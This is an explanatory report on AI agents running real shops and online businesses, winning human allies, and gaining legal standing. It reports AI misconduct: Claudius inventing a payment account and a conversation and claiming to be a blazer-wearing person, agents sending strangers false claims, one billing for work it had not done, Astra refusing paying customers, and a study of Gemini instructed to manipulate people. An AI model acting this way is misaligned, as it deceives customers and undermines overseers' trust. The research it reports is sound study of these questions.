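Claudius lost money. It was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch chocolate milk, and it refused orders for dangerous items. But when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It sold tungsten cubes, which an employee had first requested as a joke, at a loss, and it gave discount codes to people who pressed for them. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when staff made up 99% of the customers, Claudius agreed and announced the end of discount codes, but it was offering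 them again within days.

At the end of March, Claudius also invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and the next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't know what set this off, but mentions that Claudius had discovered some real deceptions in the setup, such as that its "email" was actually Slack.

Anthropic attributed most of the mistakes to missing tools and loose instructions, and the second phase let it check that explanation. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers this phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius now had a customer database and a web browser, could collect payment before ordering, and could see what each item had cost. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as its manager, and a third designed merchandise. The business expanded to New York and London,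 and loss-making weeks largely disappeared, but it still could not reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was to make Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The manager helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was introduced, but refunds tripled, and it approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for each one it refused. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

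Anthropic's employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. The better results therefore reflect a newer model, better tools and customers who haggled less, and no run of the shop tested these changes separately. People still saved the agents from mistakes. Claudius and its manager were about to agree to a fixed price for a January delivery of onions when an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

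### The newsroom

As fewer colleagues tried to trick Claudius, Anthropic lent both versions of the set-up to the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom. Reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The manager agent did not protect the business. One reporter produced a document supposedly proving that the company existed partly to bring the newsroom fun, along with fake minutes of a board meeting that suspended the manager's powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius took them seriously enough to pass them on.

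Few ordinary customers would forge board minutes to get a free snack, so the newsroom is a poor guide to what such an agent would earn in a normal office. It is a better guide to what could happen to an agent with a lot of money, because that agent would attract people willing to go to that much trouble. If an agent gives its money to whoever argues best, those people hold much of its influence.

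### Andon Market

Luna's shop in San Francisco opened on 10 April 2026, according to Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices*. Before that, Luna had haggled with suppliers, bought an internet connection and signed the shop up for waste collection, NBC News reported in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. But it ordered too many toilet seat covers and, as Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reported, too many candles. Luna expected to make a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU this was unlikely. When they said this, Luna had sold about $2,000 of goods and spent about $15,000 on stock.

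By September its $100,000 was down to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model, according to an SFGate reporter whom Slashdot quotes. The reporter found nobody else in the shop on a sunny weekday afternoon, although the street gets plenty of passers-by. The clerk was not allowed to sell him a soda, so he had to order it from Luna by telephone, and Luna misheard "Olipop" as "lollipop". When a writer from *IEEE Spectrum* spoke to the clerk about an hour into a shift, two customers had come in and taken free pins and stickers without buying anything.

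The remaining balance probably understates the shop's losses. Five months' rent at around $7,500 a month and the first $15,000 of stock add up to about $52,500, before any wages, but Luna's balance fell by only $40,000. Either sales covered the difference, which seems unlikely in such a quiet shop, or Andon Labs paid some of the bills with other funds.

It is also unclear how much of the managing Luna does. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's website, Luna wrote that it approves orders and changes to staff schedules by itself and turns to "the Board", its human overseers, for problems such as a broken checkout tool. The shop's clerk, Felix Carson, told *IEEE Spectrum*, "It's almost like I'm running the store", and described Luna as an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignores its requests to look for something in the back room, because he would have to leave the sales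 floor. Luna also keeps mistaking an electrical cover built into the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to pick it up. Even so, he calls it a decent manager and likes its flexibility over time off.

In the August dismissal, people at Andon Labs similarly prompted Luna's recommendation and then carried it out. According to SFGate, the worker had left their post during shifts and charged snacks to the shop's card. Luna had written earlier that it could "technically" fire people, but it could only recommend dismissal.

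### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened on 18 April 2026, managed by an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini and had a budget of about $21,000 (Business Today, 2026). Mona arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. Then it ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its stranger purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame", according to Andon Labs' account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026).

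On some days Mona bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. She said Mona forgets having placed an order once that order drops out of the window (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*).

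Landymore wrote in a 12 May headline that the agent was "inexorably" driving the café out of business. Three days later, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covered the same few weeks. A social media account called Sensemaker put sales in the first two weeks at 44,000 kronor, a little under $5,000, which was a lively start for a new café. But Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported that less than $5,000 of the budget remained by early May. Much of the money had gone on one-off set-up costs, so it was too early to conclude that the café was either booming or failing.

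*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026), published in November, gives later and clearer figures. The café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in. Sales in the first two weeks averaged about 3,100 kronor a day. If customers spent 100 kronor each, that was about 30 purchases a day, and trade has since fallen by more than two thirds. Fading curiosity is the obvious explanation, although the food and the season may have played a part. A café with so little cash in May and so few customers in November would normally have closed, which suggests that Andon Labs is covering its losses.

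### Businesses without premises

Andon Labs' latest trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, replaced the shop with online businesses. It began on 30 November 2026. Three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. Faisal (2026) describes the rules in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, a browser, email and a way to take payments. The agents could not contact strangers to sell to them, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to offer something customers could not get by asking a chatbot.

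| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first because it lost the least. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away people who were ready to pay. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs explained that Astra had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy, though this conclusion rested more on pessimism than on data. Fable's best sellers were energy-code reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes. Andon Labs' results show that the funeral business took $338 from two sales but lost $503, more than any of the other fourteen businesses.

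Fable was closer to breaking even than it appears from the table. Its five businesses took in $698 and lost $1,013 in total, so they must have spent about $1,711. All of its sales came through Google advertisements, and 1.7% of the people who clicked bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, and the five businesses together would have lost about $70. That estimate leaves out the cost of running the model, which Andon Labs did not publish, and any cost of filling the additional orders.

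Another company's results were worse. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave seven models $300 each, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible, and none made any. Almost all of them chose to sleep most of the time, and one billed strangers for work it had not done. The trial cost about $2,800 in model use and $360 in purchases. In the company's earlier *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, one agent took over an existing iPhone app for 24 hours. The app went from 61 users to 66 with no new revenue, and the agent's cash fell from $350 to $250.50. GPT 5.6 Sol averages $9,619 in a simulated year on Andon Labs' leaderboard.

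### What the simulation predicted

Vending-Bench predicted the memory problems well. Agents in the simulation lost track of which deliveries had arrived, much as Mona forgot its orders and Luna forgot its attendance policy. Claudius's claim to be a man in a blazer resembles the simulated agent's report to the FBI. In both cases, a mistake grew over many messages until the agent was acting on a story it had made up. ZenML's *Long-Running Autonomous Agent Evaluation in Simulated and Real-World Business Environments* reports that newer models cope better with thousands of turns, though their performance still deteriorates.

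The simulation also predicted bad ordering, but only the kinds it modeled, such as buying too many cans of a drink. Because it doesn't include a kitchen, it can't show an agent buying eggs that nobody is able to cook.

The original Vending-Bench models customers with a formula, so they can't ask the agent for discounts. The simulated agent bargains only with wholesalers, as a buyer. In a real shop, most people want something from the agent, and a model trained to be helpful tends to give it to them. Anthropic explains many of Claudius's losses this way. The simulation therefore left out the situation in which this weakness costs the most. Andon Labs drew on its real deployments when it built the harder Vending-Bench 2. Designers can add a problem to a simulation after it appears in a real shop, but other problems may appear in the next one.

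The simulation also leaves out staff and publicity. Its helper program fills the machine whenever the agent asks, while Carson decides for himself which of Luna's requests make sense. The simulation has no newspapers, so a business can't attract visitors by being run by an AI.

### Why a good simulated year does not carry over

Costs explain a lot of the shop's losses. The simulated vending machine costs $2 a day, which the profit on a few drinks covers. Rent at Andon Market is about $250 a day. The shop is open 56 hours a week, so one clerk at an assumed $20 an hour adds $160 a day. If half the price of each item is profit, Luna has to sell about $820 of goods a day to cover rent and wages, before paying for electricity or its own computing. In its first two weeks it sold about $150 a day. Even if Luna had learned to control stock very well, that would not have closed the gap.

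The simulation also has built-in demand, so an agent that keeps the machine full at sensible prices will have buyers. Luna had to decide what kind of shop a street in San Francisco lacked, and it chose one selling candles, board games and books. The agents in Make Me a Million-Bench had to find something that strangers wanted badly enough to buy within three days. Both problems are harder than restocking, and neither is part of the simulation.

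Many models have found a profitable strategy in the simulation, but a given real shop may not have one, so an agent could do everything right there and still lose money.

The two kinds of test don't rank models alike either. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in Vending-Bench 2 but made 11 of the 12 sales in the real trial. GPT-6 Astra topped the simulated leaderboard, while its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, sold nothing in the real trial but still ranked first there by profit. With five businesses per model and three days of trading, luck could account for much of this, but the result does show that an agent can rank well on profit by holding back.

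### Subsidy, publicity and other people's work

Andon Labs took the lease and guarantees the wages, so Luna and Mona can keep trading after an independent owner would have had to stop. Their survival is therefore no evidence of skill. Losses can also make an agent look worse than it is, because an independent owner might move a badly located shop or choose cheaper premises, while Luna was given premises on a three-year lease. According to *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (Leib, 2026), Backlund said the founders' goal was to understand how models behave in situations that will become common. They did not set out to make as much money as possible.

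Press coverage probably raised early sales. Andon Market's website advertises its appearance on the front page of the *New York Times*, coverage that few new gift shops could expect. But some visitors come to see the AI, take a free sticker and leave, so more visitors may not mean many more sales. *I went to the AI-run store in SF*, on iter.ca, describes a visit in April, while the shop was in the news, when there were few customers and two employees with little to do. Publicity may also lose the shop some sales. Buying a drink by telephone makes sense as a demonstration, but it is slower than paying the clerk, and some people who only want a drink will go elsewhere.

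Staff corrections hide some of the agent's mistakes. When Carson ignores a pointless request, or a barista takes a sandwich off the menu because the bread has not come, the business loses less than it would if they followed Luna's or Mona's instructions to the letter. Estimating the agent's own contribution would require a record of these corrections, which the accounts don't include. Good staff also contribute to a human manager's success, but Andon Labs guarantees these employees' pay however badly the agent manages them.

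The agents may also have had poor tools or poor instructions. The second phase of Project Vend suggests that tools matter a great deal, though other things changed too. In InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав’ярнею* (2026), the Ukrainian restaurateur Artem Yatsenko argues that Mona got into trouble because it was told to run a café without the usual limits on what to do, not because it was stupid. He has a point about the gloves and napkins, since a simple spending limit might have prevented those purchases. But a manager should know that a café without a stove can't use 120 eggs.

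Finally, each real shop is a single trial. Andon Labs runs a model through its simulation hundreds of times, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, but there is only one Andon Market and one Stockholm café, each with its own agent, location and staff. The café's results can't show whether Gemini is worse at running a shop than Claude, because the two agents never ran the same business.

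### How much a loss proves

Many competent people lose money in a new shop's first months, so a loss is weak evidence of an incapable manager. Suppose, for illustration, that a capable manager would have a 60% chance of losing money at Andon Market over the first five months, and an incapable one a 95% chance. A loss would then be only about 1.6 times as likely under the incapable manager (0.95 / 0.60). Someone who initially gave Luna a 50% chance of being capable should lower that estimate to about 39%. If almost anyone would have lost money running the shop, both probabilities are close to 100% and the loss is almost no evidence.

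An assessor can learn more from individual mistakes. A capable manager would almost never order eggs for a café that can't cook them, or keep asking a clerk to pick up part of the floor. Such mistakes don't depend on the rent or the location, and they point to particular weaknesses in memory and in understanding a physical place. An assessor who wants to know what these agents lack should therefore read their messages and orders before their accounts.

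Even a well-documented weakness is specific to the model and tools tested. In August, Luna was still running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is well behind the strongest models of late 2026. The two phases of Project Vend were only months apart. The online trials are better evidence of a present limit, because they used some of the strongest public models and produced no profitable business. But three days is very little time for any new business to become profitable.

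The agents' successes support firmer conclusions than their losses do. Real wholesalers opened accounts for Mona, and real people took jobs after talking to Luna. Unlike persuading a simulated landlord, these successes set a lower bound on what the agents can do with Andon Labs' money and name. An agent that loses money can also still have influence as long as somebody covers the loss. Luna, for example, has changed what its staff do all day, even though it has never earned enough to cover its rent.

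Measuring how much the agent itself affects a shop's results would require comparing it with a human manager who has the same budget, lease, clerks and telephone. Andon Labs has not reported such a comparison for either shop. With only one pair of shops, much of any difference could still be due to luck. Several pairs would be expensive, but they could show whether Andon Market loses money because of Luna or because few people in that street want to buy candles and board games.

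## Can a test show whether an AI can win allies?

Luna's clerks do what it asks partly because Andon Labs guarantees their pay, so their cooperation is weak evidence that Luna can win people over. A better example of an ally is a supplier who gives the shop credit because it has always paid on time, or a neighbour who speaks up for it at a planning meeting. People like these usually have a history with the agent and want something from it, such as money, information or attention. They can also check what it tells them, ask others about it, stop dealing with it, warn people off or retaliate. A test limited to a single conversation captures very little of these relationships.

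People have more reason to be honest when they expect to deal with each other again. Suppose a supplier could gain $300 by cheating an agent today, but would earn $100 from every later deal if it stayed honest. Cheating then pays unless the supplier expects at least three more deals. If each deal has a probability δ of leading to another, the expected number of further deals is δ / (1 − δ), which reaches three when δ is 0.75. In a one-off conversation δ is zero, and the only reasons to keep a promise are conscience and the law. Reputation has the same effect as a higher δ, because a supplier that cheats one customer may lose others who hear about it. The agent's partners have to make the same calculation about whether the agent will cheat them.

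### Simulated people

A tester can have a language model play a person by giving it written instructions. For a customer, the tester might tell it to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle and stay in character. For a citizen, the tester describes someone's age, job and political views. The model then writes that person's side of the conversation, one message at a time. τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, simulates customers this way. The agent being tested can look up and change orders in a database, has to follow company policy, and passes if the database ends up in the correct state.

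In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers with 451 real people on 165 of these tasks, and compared them with 31 language models playing the same parts. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. Simulated customers tended to volunteer all the necessary details at once and rarely lost their temper. As a customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for the people, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of theirs.

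The simulators also rated the agent too generously. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the human participants, it overstated their willingness to use the agent again by 0.83 points, on a scale with at most five options. This error matters for a study of allies because an alliance depends on people being willing to deal with the AI again. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Zhou and colleagues also rewrote one simulator's instructions based on their findings. Some of its behaviors became more human, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

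The error can go in either direction, so a tester can't correct for it by marking every agent down a little. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most of their nine groups, and gave them 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent throughout. With Americans, GPT-4o succeeded 39.0% of the time on tasks where its success rate with simulated customers had been 60%, and 30.8% of the time on tasks where that rate had been zero.

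Part of that second gap may come from how the researchers chose the tasks. They sorted tasks by the agent's results in five simulated runs, and an agent that failed a task all five times would probably succeed in some of another five. Averaged over all difficulty levels, the agent succeeded 50% of the time with simulated customers and 45.2% with Americans, so a tester who looked only at the average would have seen a small error and missed the larger errors at particular levels.

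Results also depend on which model simulates the customer. On the full set of retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. The simulation also represented some people worse than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the gap between simulated and real results was nearly twice as large for the second group. An agent that seems good at winning over the public in a simulation might therefore do much worse with some groups of real people.

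These studies are about customer service, where both sides want the agent to succeed. A landlord asked to lower the rent wants the agent to fail, and neither study shows how much a simulated landlord would differ from a real one. If language models give in more readily than people, the error could be much larger than the 14-point gap between people and the easiest simulator. Simulated people also forget the agent when the tester resets the program. The tester can give them memories and neighbours to gossip with, but then has to decide how quickly a bad reputation spreads.

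### Paid volunteers

Testing an AI on real people avoids the problem of simulated replies, but the laboratory setting creates other problems. In a Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people (3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India). They define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, unlike persuasion through facts and sound arguments.

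Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read a set of one-sided flip cards, which served as the baseline. The others discussed the topic with the model for at least five exchanges. The model had a hidden goal in both versions of the discussion. In one, the researchers instructed it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In the other, they gave it no such instruction and told it not to deceive anyone. Afterwards the participants gave their opinion again and chose whether to act on it.

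| Domain | Opinion | Action without money | Action with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | For or against a policy | Sign a petition | Donate part of a bonus to a campaign group |
| Finance | How to divide a sum between a safe fund and a risky one | Ask to see a financial adviser | Invest part of a bonus |
| Health | Which of two supplements to prefer | Ask to see a health adviser | Give up part of a bonus for a trial supply |

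The model was most effective in finance, where both versions beat the flip cards at strengthening opinions, reversing them and getting people to invest. On public policy, both versions changed more opinions and won more petition signatures than the cards, but donations did not differ significantly. The model was least effective in health, where only the version told to manipulate reversed more opinions than the cards, and the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening them. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the cards may have been unusually persuasive on health topics because they looked like reviews from a focus group.

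The researchers also used a language model to search the public-policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques. The AI being tested used at least one in 30.3% of its messages when instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when not. Yet the more manipulative version did not change significantly more minds or win significantly more signatures. This comparison is good evidence because the researchers randomly assigned people to the two versions. Manipulation may still help sometimes, since the manipulative version did better on one measure in finance and one in health, where nobody counted the techniques.

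Appeals to fear and guilt were more common in conversations where people did not move towards the model's position, while attacks on an out-group were more common where they did. Appeals to fear may have put people off, or the model may have used them when someone was already resisting. Either way, an assessor can't estimate how much influence a model has by counting manipulative messages in its logs. The count also depends on the participants, since the model used manipulative techniques more often with simulated people than with real ones.

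Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. They were more willing to commit money in the health and policy tasks, for example, although the model strengthened their opinions less. Someone who measured only opinions would have misjudged where the model most affected people's behavior.

This is a careful study of what one conversation can do, but its design leaves out most of what makes an alliance. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, so the researchers barred participants from leaving the browser window to stop them from looking these up. Outside the study, a wary donor would search for an unfamiliar charity and quickly discover that it did not exist. Participants also could not ask a friend or come back a month later to complain that the supplement did nothing. The petition was anonymous,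 so signing it did not risk anyone's reputation, and the money came from a bonus the researchers had promised.

Longer paid studies could let people meet the same agent several times and check its claims between meetings. But the pay would still give them a reason to keep talking to an agent they would otherwise ignore, so these studies would not show whether the agent could get a reply without it, which is often the hardest part of finding an ally.

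### The open internet

AI Digest, an organisation that explains AI to the public, has been testing agents on people it doesn't pay to take part. In its AI Village, models from several companies each get a computer, internet access and email, share a group chat, and pursue a goal while anyone can watch. In spring 2025, the first four agents were asked to raise money for charity. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that they raised $1,984 over 30 days of about two hours each, with $1,481 going to Helen Keller International and $503 to the Malaria Consortium. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work, including setting up the donation page, running a Twitter account and sending out a press release.

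The agents then chose to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how 23 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco on 18 June 2025. The agents had emailed only a handful of venues in 26 days, and had spent four days searching for a list of 93 contacts that one of them had made up. AI Digest eventually told them to stop looking for a venue and pick a park, and it also provided someone to stream the event.

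The agents did find one clear ally, Larissa Schiavo, who saw a tweet asking for someone to run the event and volunteered the day before it. Claude 3.7 emailed her 15 minutes later with the place, the time and what she would have to do. Schiavo writes in *PRIMARY HOPE* that one of her reasons was an interest in the psychology of AI models. The agents therefore attracted her partly through the novelty of being AI agents, which an AI bookkeeper asking for a favour in a few years may not have.

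For much of this time, visitors could talk to the agents in the group chat. One visitor offered to phone a venue for the agents, then pointed out that they could book it online. AI Digest closed the chat to visitors during the next goal. Later in the year, the agents started blogs on Substack, a newsletter site, with instructions to "establish an audience". AI Digest's *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere* (2025) describes them promoting one another's posts and commenting on other people's sites. The most popular blog, by Claude Opus 4.5, gained 98 subscribers in a week. But Tekofsky notes in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the agents' audience and customers were often people who already watched the Village.

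The agents found strangers harder to reach. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) reports that they emailed more than 50 charities and got no replies. In early 2026 they tried to organise park clean-ups, and their formal requests for helpers also went unanswered. They did get 13 volunteers, according to AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*, a summary that a language model wrote from the logs. One volunteer, Alice, spread the word on Tumblr, brought a group of her own, and cleaned a park in Philadelphia before the planned event. A recruit who brings in others helps an organiser far more than one extra sign-up does, and no simulation score would have predicted that the agents would find one.

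### Why the second fundraiser raised less

In spring 2026, AI Digest again gave the agents a fundraising goal, using newer models and a similar number of hours. The agents raised $510 for Doctors Without Borders. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) does not think the newer agents were worse at fundraising and points to changes in the conditions.

The main difference in 2026 was that people were less keen to follow along. Viewers had been the largest source of donations in 2025, when they could talk to the agents and help them, but by 2026 the chat was closed. An AI fundraiser was also less of a novelty, because many people were now using agents at work. The agents aimed most of their promotion at other AIs, continuing to post on the websites for agents where they had just spent a week. On one blogging platform with 187,460 comments, Claude Opus had written all but 190.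 GPT-5.4 gathered barely ten followers on Twitter, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gained hundreds the year before.

The drop in the number of donors explains only part of the fall. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, another machine-written summary, counts 17 donors in 2026. The agents' 2025 appeal, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, listed 17 supporters for one charity and nine for the other, or 26 if nobody gave to both. On that count, the average gift fell from about $76 to $30. If the 17 donors in 2026 had given as much on average as those in 2025, the agents would have raised about $1,300. Gifts could have shrunk because the agents lost an audience that felt involved, or because one or two generous people had raised the 2025 average. The totals aren't enough to tell which.

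The agents also believed for weeks that they only had to beat $232, because they had seen only part of the 2025 total, and they celebrated when they passed it. They worked under stricter rules too. *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026), a post by one of the agents, quotes their human overseer's order: "No unsolicited outreach to humans." Human fundraisers depend heavily on asking strangers, so the ban left untested much of the skill that an assessor would want to measure. It also makes the agents' choice of audience look less foolish, since websites for agents were among the few places they could still post freely.

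The rule came from earlier trials. In 2025, Village agents had sent strangers unsolicited emails, many containing false claims, and AI Digest tightened its instructions in response. Websites had also started keeping agents out. Reddit suspended one agent during the first fundraiser, and moderators at the blogging site Hashnode deleted a post during the second.

Social trials differ from ordinary benchmarks because people remember earlier trials and tell others what they learned. A tester can run Vending-Bench a hundred times and average the results, because the simulated wholesalers have no memory of previous runs. The first AI fundraiser was a novelty, but the next one had to ask people who had already seen it done. In Dahl's terms, each trial can change the probability that someone gives when an agent asks, so testers can't treat that probability as fixed and estimate it better by running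 more trials. It might also rise, if people came to trust agents that had behaved well.

Even a successful result can go out of date. If a model raised $1,984 from curious viewers in 2025, the result shows only what it could do with those viewers at that time, and the same model might raise nothing today. A model that solves a mathematics problem in a test, by contrast, should still be able to solve it a year later. To compare an old model with a new one at winning support, testers would have to run both at the same time and assign people to them at random. That would be possible with email appeals but hard with public campaigns, where both models would be competing for the same donors.

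### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

The Village agents generally campaigned openly as AIs, which brought them curious helpers but also got them banned. Whether disclosure would help or hurt an agent elsewhere seems to depend on what it asks for.

Labeling a message as AI-generated makes little difference if the goal is only to change someone's mind. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports on an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read messages about public policy. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the effect did not differ significantly between messages attributed to an AI, messages attributed to a human expert and messages with no label.

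*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found the same for live conversations. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to a persuasive chatbot about a policy issue. Their opinions moved by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without an AI label and by 13.1 with a prominent one. The label gave them almost no new information, since at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to a chatbot. But when the researchers also disclosed the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points. People who had read the instructions also supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot. An agent that relies on hidden motives could therefore persuade many people and still turn them against it once they discovered those motives.

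Everyone in that experiment had to exchange at least two messages with the chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that people in a real campaign could ignore it, so their result doesn't show whether a label would stop people from replying.

An AI label seems to matter more when people choose partners and divide money. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people played a game in groups of three. In each round, at least two players had to agree on how to divide 12 points, and they could leave the third with nothing. All the players were human, but the researchers presented some of them as AIs. In mixed groups, the players presented as AIs earned about 18% less.

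The "AIs" were at a disadvantage mostly because they got a smaller share when they were included in an agreement, and less because they were excluded. They were in the final agreement in 83.5% of rounds, against 88.2% for players whom the others saw as human, so a tester who only counted agreements would have missed most of the gap. The gap did not shrink noticeably over ten rounds with the same partners, and it was about as large when the "AI" was supposedly acting for a human. This last result matters for legal standing as well as for allies, since an agent may have to negotiate on behalf of a person or a company.

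No AI took part in the experiment, so it measures only the effect of the label. A real agent might win back the 18% by bargaining better, or lose more by bargaining worse. Other studies have found smaller penalties or none. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate, *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) found that people who could exchange messages cooperated with an AI as much as with a human. In a game where players saw only anonymous totals, *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that the group's behavior predicted how much people contributed, but the label on a teammate did not.

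The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes a recurring "machine penalty", in which people cooperate less with a partner they know to be artificial, but concludes that AI has no consistent effect on cooperation. The results may be mixed because communication helps, though nobody has tested this explanation directly. Players in the bargaining game made offers by choosing squares on a grid, while a few words from the AI were enough to sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

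The people in the prisoner's dilemma also most often played tit-for-tat, which answers a betrayal with a betrayal, when their partner was human, but most often cooperated with the AI whatever it did. An agent that noticed this could exploit such people for a while, and the cooperation rate alone would not reveal this. How long they would tolerate it is unknown, because the AI in the experiment behaved much the same way in every condition.

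Disclosure may also affect an agent's human allies. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organisations were trusted less when they disclosed that they had used AI. A charity might like an agent's work and still not want its donors to know that an AI did it. To find out how much of an agent's success depends on disclosure, a tester would need a comparison group that doesn't know it is dealing with an AI. Researchers can arrange this in a laboratory if participants consent and are told afterwards, but on the open internet it means deceiving strangers, as University of Zurich researchers did on Reddit.

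## Can a test show whether an AI can gain legal standing?

Money alone does not give an agent a name to put on a contract, but an ally can. An assessor who asks whether an AI could gain legal standing might mean whether it could own property and make contracts in its own name, control a company that does these things, or make the decisions while a person signs.

*Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) reports that no court or country has recognised an AI as a legal person, with one doubtful exception. Saudi Arabia announced at a technology investment conference in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, but it never released any confirming documents. Companies have long been legal persons, so an AI might act through one, although lawyers disagree about whether the company would still need a human in control. Signing on an AI's behalf is legally ordinary, because a person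 can sign a contract that software chose or drafted, and that person then owes the money.

An AI could also have legal standing in some respects and not others. Under what Liebman calls the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything that has legal rights or duties, which is why ships and towns can be persons. Under the bundle theory, personhood is a cluster of separate rights and duties, such as owning things or being liable for harm. The bundle theory is more useful to an assessor, who can check each right separately. For example, a US appeals court held in 2025 that an AI can't be an author under the Copyright Act, but it didn't rule on leases or bank accounts.

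### American laws against AI personhood

According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (September 2026), legislators in 12 US states have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI legal personhood or declare that it is not conscious, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed such laws. Idaho's 2022 law provides that AI, along with animals, inanimate objects and the environment, "shall not be granted personhood". Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood.

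AI Frontiers describes North Dakota's 2023 law as a ban too. But Liebman points out that legislators removed the prohibition before passing the bill and replaced it with a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's other statutes. Liebman's reading seems more reliable because Liebman follows the bill through its amendments.

Tennessee's bill excludes AI from the legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person". It passed the Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2 in April 2026 (AI Law Wiki, 2026), and the governor then signed it (AI Law Wiki, *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026*, 2026). *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) still listed the bill as pending in late June, apparently in error.

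In March, Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 for a bill that would deny AI systems legal personhood, and a Senate committee approved it in April, according to PolicyRisk's *HB 3546* (2026). LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no action after 21 April, when the bill joined the list awaiting debate in the full Senate. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would also bar AI systems from legal personhood and declare them nonsentient, but it was still in a House committee in March.

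AI Frontiers expects these laws to have little immediate effect, because AI systems had no legal rights in these states anyway. They mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood in future cases.

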